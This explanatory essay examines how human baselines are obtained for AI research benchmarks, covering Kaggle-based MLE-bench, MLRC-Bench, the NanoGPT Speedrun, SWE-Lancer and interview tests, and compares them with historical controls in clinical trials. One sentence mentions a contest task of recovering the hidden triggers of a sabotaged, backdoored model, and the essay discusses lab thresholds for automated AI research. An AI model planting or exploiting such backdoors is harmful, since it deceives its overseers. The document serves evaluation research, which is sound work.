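# Human baselines for AI research ability: existing records compared with recruited trials

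## What a human baseline is and the two ways to obtain one

A human baseline is a human result that evaluators compare with an AI system's result on the same task. In AI research, the task might be to train a small model to the highest accuracy within a fixed amount of computing, or to reproduce the experiments in a published paper. The AI's score is hard to interpret without this comparison, since an accuracy of 70% could be what a student reaches in an afternoon or more than any specialist has achieved.

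In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators report human results beside AI results wherever they have them. They also warn that raw benchmark scores can show AI getting closer to automating research without showing how far off it still is, because benchmark tasks are tidier than the job, where goals are ambiguous, projects run longer and depend on one another, and feedback is messy. A human baseline only partly helps, because it measures the gap between AI and people on the test's tasks but not how much those tasks differ from a researcher's whole job.

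Some AI developers' safety policies also compare models with human researchers. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for automated AI research is met if the company's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. A second trigger, a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation, doesn't require anyone to take a test. The safeguards Anthropic recommends beyond the threshold include security strong enough to stop state-backed groups from stealing a model. OpenAI's equivalent, as quoted in the forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, includes "a superhuman research-scientist agent". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches a threshold at this level, which the company calls Critical,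 needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the wording may change.

"Superhuman" has no meaning without a human score for comparison, and neither policy's phrase specifies one. According to the forum post, OpenAI's indicators are not measurable. The proposed fix is to halt when the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, passes two months. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI succeeds half the time. This fix also needs a human baseline, because someone has to establish how long the tasks take people.

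### Records and trials

Evaluators get the human number in one of two ways.

A historical record is a set of results that people produced before the AI evaluation and for another purpose. Suppose a hospital ran a public contest in 2019 to predict which patients would return within a month, and 900 teams competed for the prize. In 2026 an evaluator gives an AI the same data, scores its predictions by the contest's rules and looks up where they would have ranked. MLE-bench, a benchmark built from past contests on the site Kaggle, works this way.

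In a recruited trial, evaluators recruit people to attempt the same tasks as the AI under set conditions. For example, an evaluator might pay ten machine-learning engineers to spend eight hours each on the hospital problem, with the same data, instructions and computer as the AI. The people who attempt the tasks are called baseliners. The best-known recruited trial is RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that human experts also attempted.

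Cost is the obvious reason to prefer a record. Chan and colleagues note that skilled machine-learning participants are expensive to recruit, while comparing one more AI with an existing expert baseline costs very little. An evaluator who reuses a two-year-old trial for a new model also saves money, but the comparison has some of the same problems as one based on a record, because the people did their work at a different time from the AI. The old trial still counts as a recruited trial because the evaluators set its conditions with a comparison to AI in mind.

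### The normalised score

Tasks come in different units (percent correct, seconds, prediction error), so evaluators often rescale the results. On the rescaled version, 0 is a weak starting solution and 1 is a chosen strong human or reference result:

normalised score = (AI result − starting result) / (human result − starting result)

In the hospital contest, the starting solution, a simple model that comes with the task, gets 60% of cases right, and the AI gets 70%. If the human result is the contest winner's 80%, the AI scores (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5, halfway from the starting solution to the winner. If the human result is instead the baseliners' average of 68%, the AI scores (70 − 60) / (68 − 60) = 1.25, meaning its improvement over the starting solution is 25% larger than the baseliners' average improvement. Depending on which human result they use, researchers could therefore report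 the same predictions as halfway to human level or above it, without any error in arithmetic.

The formula also works where lower is better, as with prediction error, because both differences change sign together. Scores can become extreme when the human result is close to the starting one. If the human had reached only 61%, the same AI would score 10. Such scores can distort an average over many tasks. For example, scores of 10 and 0.5 average to 5.25, which describes neither task. The score also depends on the starting solution. With a better one, at 65%, the AI's score against the contest winner falls from 0.5 to about 0.33, though neither the AI's result nor the winner's has changed.

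A score of 1 therefore means only that the AI matched the human result in the denominator. Interpreting such a score mostly means finding out what that human result was.

### Four ways in which human scores differ

One difference is which people, and which of their attempts, count toward the score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI with people across general cognitive abilities, proposes testing a sample of adults who have finished secondary school or the equivalent and are representative of the population. That group suits a comparison of general abilities, but it would be an odd choice for AI research, where most such adults could not begin the task and where Anthropic's threshold concerns the company's own research staff. Chan and colleagues ask that results clearly specify the participants' skill level, since the gap between people and AI depends on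 it.

A human baseline can depend as much on which attempts are counted as on who made them. In the hospital example, 80% and 68% came from different people, but they could just as easily have been the best and average scores of the same ten engineers. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, developers should state how many people took part and briefly justify the human figure if it is neither the average nor the same measure they used for the model.

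Human scores also differ in the time and effort behind them. A contest team may work for three months for a chance at prize money, while a baseliner works for a day for a flat fee. Even a genuine result from one arrangement may be a poor guide to how the same person would perform under the other.

The AI may also have seen the answers. Chan and colleagues point out that some evaluations come from public sources such as GitHub, Kaggle and published papers, which may have ended up in a model's training data, and that the evaluation can then overstate the model's ability. This is called leakage, a term that also covers solutions the AI can reach during the test, for instance through a web search. Leakage inflates the AI's result but does not affect the human one, so it is a different kind of problem from a badly chosen comparison group. Recruiting people does not remove it if the task was already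 public.

Finally, people and AI may have worked under different conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people the same instructions, worked examples, response format and access to external tools as the AI. An evaluator can try to do this in a recruited trial. With an existing record, the human conditions are already fixed, so the evaluator can only restrict the AI to match them, for example by withholding software that did not exist when the record was set. *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for developers to report any important differences that remain.

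These differences tend to occur together. A large prize attracts more entrants and makes each work harder, and the organisers of public contests often publish the winning solutions, which developers of later models may collect as training data.

### The parallel in medicine

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar choice for decades. To learn whether a drug works, they need to know how patients fare without it, and they can either look at past patients or follow new ones. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines both options. A historical control is a group of patients treated at an earlier time. A concurrent control group comes from the same population as the patients on the new drug, and researchers follow both groups in one trial over the same period. They usually also randomise, which means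 assigning patients to the groups by chance. Apart from chance differences, this makes the groups similar in age, severity of illness and even characteristics that nobody thought to measure.

A historical control gives no such protection. *Management of trials in the development of cancer chemotherapy* (1978) reports the statistician Marvin Schneiderman's remark that using one almost assumes you already know everything that determines how patients respond. According to the paper, that assumption is hardly ever true. For instance, patients at university hospitals might be coming in earlier in their disease than they used to, and researchers would then credit the new drug for the better results.

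Sacks, Chalmers and Smith (1982) compared trials that used historical controls with randomised trials of the same treatments. *Virtual controls as an alternative to randomized controlled trials* summarises their findings: patients in the historical control groups seemed to do worse than control patients in the randomised trials, and statistical adjustment did not appear to correct the bias. Because a treatment is judged against its control group, the historical controls made the new treatments look more effective than they were.

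The FDA guidance calls this pattern well documented and suggests that it arises because randomised trials have stricter entry criteria, which tend to admit less sick patients. Moroz, Wilson and colleagues (2014) checked for the bias in childhood cancer in *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials*. To decide how many patients to enrol, the planners of a randomised trial forecast the control group's outcomes. They base this forecast on the data they would have used as a historical control if they had not randomised. Moroz and colleagues compared the forecasts with the control groups' actual outcomes and concluded that historical controls favour the new treatment.

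The evidence is more mixed once other designs without randomisation are included. *Virtual controls as an alternative to randomized controlled trials* contrasts Sacks's result with a review by Concato and colleagues, which looked at 99 studies on five clinical topics and found that observational studies gave on average much the same results as randomised ones. *Using Multiple Types of Studies in Systematic Reviews of Health Care Interventions* (2013) covers 49 comparisons of randomised with non-randomised trials. The effects did not differ considerably in 26 of them, differed considerably in 17, and were mixed in the other six. Both reviews cover much more than historical controls, so they do not overturn the finding of Sacks, Chalmers and Smith. They do suggest that a comparison without randomisation is often about right, but a researcher who has only that comparison cannot tell whether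 it is.

Regulators accept outside control groups only for limited uses. Participants in a European Medicines Agency workshop (2025) broadly agreed that these groups can support a decision where randomisation is not feasible, but cannot replace randomised evidence. The FDA guidance restricts them to cases where the effect is dramatic, the usual course of the disease is highly predictable and the outcome is objective.

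Some of the guidance applies to AI almost word for word. It advises researchers to choose the historical group before they compare results. Otherwise, an evaluator who picks the human score after seeing the AI's 70% can report either 0.5 or 1.25. When several outside groups are available and none is clearly best, the guidance suggests requiring the new treatment to beat the most favourable one. It also warns that a treatment can look weak because patients got too low a dose, just as a baseliner can look weak because they had too few hours.

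### Where the parallel stops

Researchers cannot randomly assign participants to be human or AI, as a clinical trial assigns patients to treatment or control. Baseliners may work in the same week as the AI, on the same computers and from the same instructions, but they come from a different population, so they are not a concurrent control group by the FDA's definition. A recruited trial has the matched conditions of a concurrent control but lacks the randomisation that makes one so persuasive. Researchers can randomise when they study people working with or without AI help, because they can assign each person to either arm. Chan and colleagues propose comparing human-AI teams, human-only teams and AI working alone, and people can be randomly assigned only between the first two.

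The direction of the error is also less predictable than in medicine, where historical controls tend to favour the new treatment. A historical record of human work can favour the AI if the people in it were not trying very hard, or count against the AI if the human score is the best of 900 entries. Leakage, where the AI has already read the human work it is compared with, has no real counterpart in medicine.

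A control group and a human baseline differ most in their purpose. A control group estimates what would have happened to the treated patients without the drug. That question has one right answer, even if nobody observes it, which is why Sacks, Chalmers and Smith could speak of bias. A human baseline represents a different worker from the one being tested, and evaluators have to choose which worker that is. The winner's 80% and the engineers' 68% can both be accurate measurements. Before calling either one biased, an evaluator would have to specify which people the AI should be compared with and how much time they would have had.

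## Competition leaderboards as the human score

Kaggle is a website where companies and research groups publish a dataset and a prediction problem, and teams compete to make the most accurate predictions, often for a cash prize. After a contest closes, the leaderboard stays online with the teams' scores.

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built *MLE-bench*, a test of machine-learning engineering, from 75 of these contests. They started with 5,673 completed competitions and dropped the Community Competitions, which are vetted less rigorously, leaving 586. They checked these by hand for relevance to present-day engineering work and excluded any whose grading they could not replicate or whose data they could not sensibly split into training and test sets. At least two engineers from leading AI companies screened each contest in the final set.

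The 75 contests are therefore the ones that AI engineers in 2024 thought worth testing, not a cross-section of Kaggle. In one, entrants predict how fast mRNA vaccine molecules break down; in another, they find ink in scans of ancient scrolls. The average prize was about $26,000. The team estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, though not necessarily one that would win anything, excluding the time to train the model. The estimate was under two hours for 22 contests, two to ten hours for 38, and more than ten hours for 15.

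An AI agent receives the contest's description and data and has 24 hours to submit a file of predictions, while human teams often had weeks or months. The evaluators grade the file with their own copy of the contest's scoring rule, usually on a new split of the data, and check where the score would have ranked on the human leaderboard.

Kaggle contests can have two leaderboards. The public leaderboard scores submissions on one part of the test data while the contest is running, and teams can often submit up to five times a day. The private leaderboard uses the rest of the data and decides the final ranking. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues used the private leaderboard because they found that submissions sometimes overfit the public one, meaning that they fit quirks of that part of the data and do worse on other data. A team that submits five times a day for two months gets 300 public scores,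 and the best of them will be partly due to luck. Public scores would therefore have been an artificially high standard for the agents, especially since the agents can check only whether their file is in a valid format and never see a score before the end.

### What a medal means

Kaggle awards bronze, silver and gold medals by final rank, and the rank a team needs depends on how many teams entered. In MLE-bench an AI gets a medal if its score would have placed high enough, even in contests that gave out no medals at the time.

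| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 entered |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 entered |

The share of teams that win a medal depends on how many teams enter. The bronze cutoff is the top 40% in a contest of 90 teams, the top 11% with 900 teams, and the top 10% with 9,000. An AI that beats three quarters of the field would therefore win a bronze in the smallest contest and no medal in the other two. The gold cutoff varies even more, from the top 10% with 90 teams to the top 0.3% with 9,000.

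The stated aim of these sliding thresholds is for a medal to reflect a similar level of achievement in contests of any size. This could work if large contests attract a bigger share of casual entrants, so that the top tenth of a huge field is about as good as the top 40% of a small one. But the thresholds depend only on the number of teams. In a contest with 90 teams, the entrants could be mostly medical imaging specialists or mostly students on the same course, and 36th place would earn a bronze either way.

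A rank also doesn't show how far apart the teams' scores were. If 200 teams score within a tenth of a percentage point of each other, a trivial improvement can lift an AI from no medal to silver, while the same climb in another contest might require a new idea. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues also report raw scores, but these are hard to combine because each contest uses its own metric.

### The 2024 results

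The best agent in the original experiments was OpenAI's o1-preview working inside AIDE, a program that has the model write, run and revise solutions repeatedly. It won a medal in 16.9% of the competitions on average, and that rate doubled when it had eight attempts at each. OpenAI's GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% with AIDE, but in only 4.4% and 0.8% with two less specialized programs, so the software around the model made as much difference as the model. Several generations of models have appeared since o1-preview, so its score doesn't show what AI can do at the end of 2026.

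The score still helps to interpret a medal rate in human terms. A team picked at random from the leaderboard of a contest with 9,000 teams has a 10% chance of holding a medal. With 900 teams the chance is 11%, and with 90 teams it is 40%. Picking one team at random from each contest, in any mixture of contests, would therefore give a medal rate between 10% and 40%. o1-preview's rate of 16.9% was inside that range, which makes it sound like an ordinary entrant.

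o1-preview beat the median human team in only 29.4% of its attempts, whereas a randomly chosen team would do so about half the time. In about 17% of attempts, it failed to submit a valid file. Yet it reached gold-medal level in 9.4% and bronze in only 3.4%. A human team with the same overall medal rate, 16.9%, would normally have more bronzes than golds, because large contests award far more bronze medals than gold.

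One possible reason for the agent's uneven results is that agents often had newer technology than the original participants, and in some older contests a modern method beats nearly the whole field. Memorised solutions are another possible reason, though the team's checks on GPT-4o found no sign of them. A steady, slightly-better-than-average competitor could also have won medals in 16.9% of competitions, so that figure alone does not show the unevenness.

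### Seven gold medals, and half of human entrants

Kaggle's Grandmaster title requires five gold medals, and Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues note that o1-preview averaged seven on MLE-bench. They add that some of the benchmark's 75 contests did not award medals on Kaggle, that its data and grading differ slightly from the originals, and that the agents often had newer technology than the human competitors.

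Even without those differences, the comparison would not work, because the number of golds depends on the number of contests entered. The agent averaged about seven golds in 75 contests, a rate of 9.4%. At that rate it would have averaged 4.7 golds in 50 contests, short of the Grandmaster requirement, and 14 in 150. A person who won five golds in 30 contests has a rate of 17%, nearly double the agent's. Comparing rates would be fairer, ideally on the same contests, but few people have entered enough of them. When the paper came out, only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. The paper uses this to argue that a perfect score on MLE-bench would be comparable to what the best competitors have achieved after years of effort.

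The other comparison comes from Weco AI, the company behind AIDE. In April 2024 it reported that AIDE beat more than half of human competitors in a set of Kaggle data science contests. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues found that the models available at the time of that announcement would have beaten the median in only about 10% of the MLE-bench contests. They took this as evidence that the MLE-bench contests were harder.

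A contest can be harder for an AI because the problem is more demanding, for instance if it involves huge image files instead of a small spreadsheet, or because the other entrants are better. The drop to 10% does not separate these two causes. In a contest for beginners, many teams submit the organisers' example with small changes, so an AI can beat half the field by doing slightly more than that, whereas in a contest with a large prize, the median team may have worked on the problem for weeks. Beating half of the human entrants is therefore a different standard in every contest, and evaluators who choose the contests also choose the people the AI is compared with, usually without knowing much about them.

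### Research contests and the distance to the winner

Kaggle contests mostly reward the skilled use of known methods. To find problems that call for new methods, *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) uses seven competitions held at machine-learning conferences and workshops from 2022 to 2024. The tasks include merging several language models into one, making a model forget particular training data, predicting rainfall from satellite images and recovering the hidden phrases that trigger a sabotaged model's bad behaviour. The team rejected contests that standard algorithms could solve or that lacked the code or data needed to rerun them.

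MLRC-Bench scores each result on a scale where the contest's own simple solution is 0 and the top human entry is 100. Agents had five hours per attempt on most tasks, and the score is for the best of eight attempts. The best agent first tested, built on an experimental version of Google's Gemini, closed an average of 9.3% of the gap between the simple solution and the top human entry.

Most of that average came from one contest. The Gemini agent scored 43.1 on rainfall prediction, 12.9 on recovering triggers and under 6 on everything else, including two results slightly below zero, where its changes made the baseline worse. Without rainfall, its average would have been 3.7. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat the Gemini agent on four of the seven tasks, but it scored −94.7 on making a model forget, which pulled its average down to −5.2. Without that task, the Claude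 agent averages 9.7 and the Gemini agent 9.9. With only seven contests, the ranking of two models can depend on a single failure.

Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o ideas taken from top participants' reports and from leading papers. Its average fell from 5.4 to 3.5, which suggests that a lack of good ideas was not its only problem. It also had trouble turning ideas into working code.

The score of 9.3 compares the agent only with the winner, who is set at 100, so it does not mean that the agent did about a tenth as well as a typical human researcher. The agent would have beaten a tenth-place team that closed 8% of the gap, but it would have been far behind one that closed 90%. MLE-bench has the reverse weakness, since a bronze shows that an AI beat most of the field but not how close it came to the best entry. An evaluator with the full leaderboard could report both the agent's rank and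 its distance from the winner.

### The NanoGPT Speedrun

A Kaggle contest ends on a fixed date, after which its human scores no longer change. The NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of quality as fast as possible, has no closing date. Anyone can take the current record-holder's code, improve it and submit a new record.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* describes the rules. Entrants use eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI training, to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a set of web text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A loss of 3.28 corresponds on average to a choice among about 27 equally likely tokens (e^3.28 ≈ 27). In the main track, the model may use at most about 124 million parameters (its adjustable numbers) per token, roughly the size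 of the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

The first training time on the leaderboard, set in May 2024, was 45 minutes. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) recounts how nearly 100 records had brought it down to 39.9 seconds by October 2026, and how a single entry then cut it to 6.7 seconds. Brunborg noticed that the computers' CPUs sat mostly idle during training and used them to build a table of which tokens follow which phrases in the training data. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

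The contest appeals to evaluators because it shows how each record was reached as well as the time. Most of the steps in Brunborg's list of records since January 2025 are small, often a cut of 1% or 2%, and each comes with a description of what changed. An evaluator can start an AI from one of these records and see how far it gets. But some of the steps aren't research. A new way of timing raised the record from 176 to 179.8 seconds although the method was the same, and a newer version of the programming library PyTorch later cut it from 178 to 173.8. According to the project's own history, AI agents also contributed to a few of these results, so the record no longer reflects human work alone.

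*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* also warns of benchmark hacking, meaning improvements that suit the contest's rules but would be of little use elsewhere. It adds that the contest can't capture effects that depend on a model's scale. People could argue about whether a table of hints is a real advance in training or a clever way to reach 3.28. Either way, that entry made the bar six times harder to reach in one day for anyone using the record as a human baseline.

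The normalised score is also a problem when it measures training time. Suppose an AI cuts the original 45 minutes (2,700 seconds) to 270 seconds. Against the 6.7-second record it scores (2,700 − 270) / (2,700 − 6.7) = 0.90, although its training still takes 40 times as long as the record-holder's. The score is this high because the early records saved minutes, while the later ones had only seconds left to save. If the evaluator uses logarithms of the times to measure proportional improvement, the same AI scores ln(2,700/270) / ln(2,700/6.7) = 0.38. This is probably the better measure, because contributors tend to reduce the time by a percentage.

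### Tests built on the speedrun

The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark, released in June 2025, splits the record history into separate tasks. An agent receives the code of one record and has to reproduce the improvement that led to the next, with or without hints such as an outline of the new method. The next record is the human baseline, and the score is the share of the speed-up that the agent recovers. For example, when people had cut the record from 204 seconds to 188.5, an agent that reached 198 would have recovered 6 of the 15.5 seconds, or 39%. Agents using the leading models of early 2025, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, struggled even with hints. The benchmark tests whether an AI can reproduce improvements that people have already found, so a perfect score would not show that it could find the next one itself.

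In 2026 agents did set new records, on a separate track of the speedrun. Entrants on this track try to reach the target in the fewest training steps, and they may change little besides the optimizer, the rule for updating the model's parameters after each batch of text. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes giving this problem to two coding agents, one running GPT-5.5 and the other Claude Opus 4.7, for two weeks in spring. Together they made about 10,000 training runs. Both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, and the Opus agent set the record at 2,930.

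People then lowered the record much further, to 2,600 steps. A few months later, *Prime Intellect's NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compared 18 models by how much of the gap they closed between the starting solution, which took 3,290 steps, and this new record. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best with 2,726 steps, which is (3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600), or 81.7% of the gap. One version of the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps, the same number that had beaten the human baseline of 2,990 in May. It scored 52.2% against the new record, but would have scored 120% against the May baseline. Some of the human progress may have come from studying what the agents had found.

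GPT-5.5's results differ widely between the two reports. It got below 2,990 steps in May but reached only 3,234 in the later comparison, closing 8.1% of the gap. The later run lasted 1.1 days and included 185 experiments, a small fraction of the effort in May, which probably explains at least part of the difference. Fable 5 closed about 41% of the gap in its first 24 hours and took 8.7 days to reach 81.7%. Comparing a percentage from this contest with another requires knowing each run's budget and the date of the human record used.

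METR has its own constrained version, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, which it uses to test models before their release. METR (2026) used it on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, and METR (2026) made it one of five tasks for Claude Opus 5.5. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". Its main reasons included the model's strong performance on the speedrun and information from Anthropic. Comparing two AI models doesn't require a human record, but judging whether a model could replace researchers does. METR was more cautious on that larger question, saying it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

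## Freelance payouts and job interview questions as the human score

Kaggle leaderboards include the scores of losing teams. Evaluators can also reuse records from freelance jobs and job interviews, but these contain much less information, often only a price or a decision to hire.

### SWE-Lancer

SWE-Lancer is a benchmark that OpenAI built from paid programming jobs. Miserendino, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark*, describe more than 1,400 tasks from the freelance site Upwork, with real payouts totaling $1 million. All came from one client, Expensify, an expense-software company that pays freelancers to work on its open-source app. The engineering tasks range from $50 bug fixes to $32,000 features, though Expensify says the smallest payout was $250.

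In an engineering task, the model gets a description of the problem and the app's code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code. The evaluators then run end-to-end tests, which operate the app in a browser as a user would. Professional software engineers wrote these tests for the benchmark, and each set went through three independent reviews. In a management task, the model reads several proposals for the same job and gets credit if it picks the one the original manager picked.

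A model's score is the total price of the tasks it gets right. The best model in the first study, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored $403,000 out of a possible $1 million.

OpenAI has used the benchmark to assess AI self-improvement, the category of its Preparedness Framework that covers automated AI research. The jobs are unrelated to AI research, but building AI systems takes a lot of software engineering. In its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that every model earned far less than the $453,800 available on the public part of the benchmark. The release version of o3 earned $86,100. OpenAI concluded that the models did poorly on its more realistic and open-ended tests and probably lacked the abilities required for a High rating, the level below Critical. Another version of o3 solved a larger share of the engineering tasks, 55%, but earned only $76,250, so which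 model ranks higher can depend on whether the score counts tasks or dollars.

Scores have risen a lot since the original study, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 8% of the public engineering tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) reported 81.4% for the new model, compared with 76.0% and 74.6% for two earlier ones. OpenAI revised the dataset in July 2025, so the 8% isn't strictly comparable, but the revision is unlikely to explain much of the tenfold rise.

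By then OpenAI had stopped using SWE-Lancer in at least some of its safety assessments. It included the engineering tasks in the self-improvement tests for GPT-5 in August 2025 but left them out of the tests for GPT-5.2-Codex that December. The 81.4% appeared in a product announcement.

### What a payout records

Expensify paid people to do all the jobs in SWE-Lancer, so the implied human score is 100%. No individual scored 100%, because none attempted all the jobs.

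Leading models failed most of the tasks in the original finding, but they may still have outperformed a typical freelancer. Suppose ten freelancers share 100 jobs. Each could do 30 of the jobs, and together they can do all 100. An AI that can do 40 fails most of the jobs but still beats every one of the freelancers. The finding shows that the models had not surpassed human performance only if "human performance" means that of the whole market, in which each job goes to somebody suited to it. A client deciding whether to replace its freelancers with an AI might want that comparison. But the payouts don't show how an AI compares with a typical freelancer, whether it scores 8% or 81.4%.

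The data contain little that could fill the gap. Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer*, a public implementation of the benchmark, lists each task's title, description, price, type and code location, along with the proposals for management tasks. It has no field for the hours worked, the freelancer's experience or the number of people who tried. It also leaves out failed attempts, as most records of finished work do.

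In Frontside's podcast interview *Paying Open Source Contributors with Puneet Lath*, Lath, Expensify's director of research and development, says that the company experimented with hiring two people for one job, paying both and using the better code. This could have produced a second attempt at each job, but Expensify stopped because the arrangement created a "weird incentive". Lath also says that some regular contributors may be recent graduates or people changing careers, so a payout alone doesn't show whether a beginner or a specialist did the work.

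The freelancers also had help that the models lacked. According to Lath, contributors propose an approach and discuss it with the company before they write the code. naterush, a forum user who looked through the benchmark, reports in *naterush's shortform* that the models did not see the comments on the original job postings. In all three postings naterush sampled, the comments included design work that described how to build the solution. About 75% of the jobs also had screenshots or videos that the models could not see. These omissions make the models look worse than they would have with the same information as the freelancers. naterush also argues that Expensify offers outsiders only self-contained jobs that need little background. That is a reason not to treat the benchmark as a sample of the company's engineering work, but it doesn't favour either the models or the freelancers, because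 both did the same jobs.

Freelancers also have to meet a different standard from models. Under Expensify's contributor rules, an experienced outside contributor and a company engineer review each change, and the freelancer loses half the payment for each bug the change causes within a set period. A model's code only has to pass the benchmark's tests, so a model could earn the full price for code that a reviewer would have sent back, or nothing for a sound solution that the tests were not written to accept. The tests can also be faulty. Inspect Evals dropped three of the 198 public engineering tasks after finding problems with them.

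For management tasks, the human score is 100% by definition, since the original manager always agrees with their own choice. If a second, equally good manager would have picked the same proposal 80% of the time, an AI with equally good judgement would also score about 80% and wrongly appear worse than the human. Guessing, on the other hand, inflates AI scores on these tasks. A model that picks at random from four proposals is right a quarter of the time, whereas a random change to the code almost never fixes a bug. GPT-4o scored 37% on the public management tasks and 8% on the engineering ones. Expensify suggests, based on results like these, that AI may join software teams first as an adviser. The gap is weak evidence for that unless one first subtracts the score expected from guessing.

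### Converting dollars into hours

METR's time horizons depend on knowing how long tasks take people, and freelance payouts look like an inexpensive way to estimate those times. If a job paid $1,000 and freelancers earn $50 an hour, the job should have taken 20 hours.

This calculation assumes that the freelancer was certain to be paid. Expensify guarantees payment only to the person whose proposal it accepts, so time spent investigating a problem may earn nothing. A freelancer who expects to win the $1,000 one time in four makes $250 per attempt on average. To average $50 an hour, they can spend only 5 hours on each attempt.

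The right answer for a particular job depends on how much of the work comes before the client chooses. Suppose a proposal takes *a* hours and the winner then spends *b* hours on the code. If *P* is the price, *w* the hourly rate and *p* the chance of winning, the freelancer earns the hourly rate on average when

*pP* = *w*(*a* + *pb*), which gives *b* = *P*/*w* − *a*/*p*

At $50 an hour, a $1,000 price covers 20 hours of work. If one in four proposals succeeds and each takes 2 hours, a freelancer spends an average of 8 hours on proposals for each job won, which leaves 12 hours for the code. The successful job then takes 14 hours, including its own proposal. If proposals take almost no time, the total is about 20 hours. If each takes 5 hours, no time is left for coding and the total is 5. The same payment is therefore consistent with any total from 5 to 20 hours, even if the evaluator knows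 the hourly rate and the odds.

SWE-Lancer's evaluators don't know freelancers' hourly rates or their chances of winning a payout. Expensify hires from around the world, so rates probably vary a lot. If rates range from $25 to $100 an hour and the chance of winning ranges from 25% to 100%, a $1,000 payout could represent anywhere from 2.5 to 40 hours of work.

Expensify's pricing adds to the difficulty. Lath describes offering "$500 or $1,000 or whatever it is depending on the bug". An offer like this reflects what the fix is worth to the company as well as how much work it expects the fix to take. A client can also raise an offer that attracts nobody suitable, and the final price then depends partly on who was looking for work.

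Expensify also used to pay more for speed. A freelancer got a 50% bonus if the company merged their code into the app within three business days, the standard price within six, and half the price within nine. A $1,000 job could therefore pay $1,500, $1,000 or $500. An evaluator who estimated hours by dividing each payment by $50 an hour would get 30 hours for the fastest freelancer and 10 for the slowest, although the fastest probably worked fewer hours.

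Converting price to hours is even less reliable for the largest jobs. At $50 an hour, the $32,000 feature comes to 640 hours, or 16 weeks of full-time work. Yet under the earlier rules, Expensify ended the contracts of freelancers who had submitted no code within 12 business days, which is 96 hours at eight hours a day. Either the company made exceptions for big features, or the price covered much more than one person's time.

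Prices may still rank jobs roughly by how long they take, since a $32,000 feature almost certainly takes longer than a $50 fix. But finding out how many hours either one takes requires timing people as they do it.

### OpenAI's interview questions

Interview questions might seem a better guide than freelance work to whether an AI could do a particular job, because companies write them to find people who can do that job. For the o3 and o4-mini system card, OpenAI tested the models on 97 multiple-choice questions about machine learning and 18 self-contained coding problems, all based on its interviews for research engineers.

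Both models got near-perfect scores on the coding problems, and OpenAI wrote that the test seemed saturated, meaning it could no longer show improvement. On the multiple-choice questions, every model since o1 had scored about the same.

The card gives no candidate's score and no pass mark, so the models can only be compared with a perfect score. They did far better than the people OpenAI hires if successful candidates typically solve 12 of the 18 coding problems, but only matched them if nearly all solve 18. An interviewer can also ask a candidate to defend an answer or change the problem halfway through, which a multiple-choice question doesn't test.

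OpenAI did not treat these scores as evidence that its models could do research. It pointed out that the interview questions take about an hour, whereas a real machine-learning research project takes from a month to more than a year. In the same card, o3 could reproduce only 44% of a set of code changes that OpenAI's employees had made. A few months earlier, OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* had rated o3-mini Medium for autonomy, the first OpenAI model to reach that level, because it was better at coding and research engineering. But the model still did poorly on tests of the real machine-learning research ability required for a High rating.

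By August 2025, OpenAI had dropped the interview questions from its self-improvement tests for GPT-5. The tests now included OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a set of 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The model gets the code and experiment records and has to work out what went wrong. The main reasoning version of GPT-5 scored highest, at 2%.

The human score for these problems is also a historical record. It is again 100%, because OpenAI's staff solved all 20, and the only published information about their time is that each problem took a team more than a day. OpenAI's models could solve every interview problem months before one of its strongest models could explain almost any of the faults that had delayed the company's researchers.

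### Anthropic's take-home test

Anthropic has published more about how people did on its test. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a take-home exam for performance engineers, who make AI programs run faster on the chips that train and serve models. Candidates receive a slow program for a simulated chip and rewrite it to finish in as few clock cycles (the chip's basic steps) as possible. More than 1,000 people have taken the exam since early 2024, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic.

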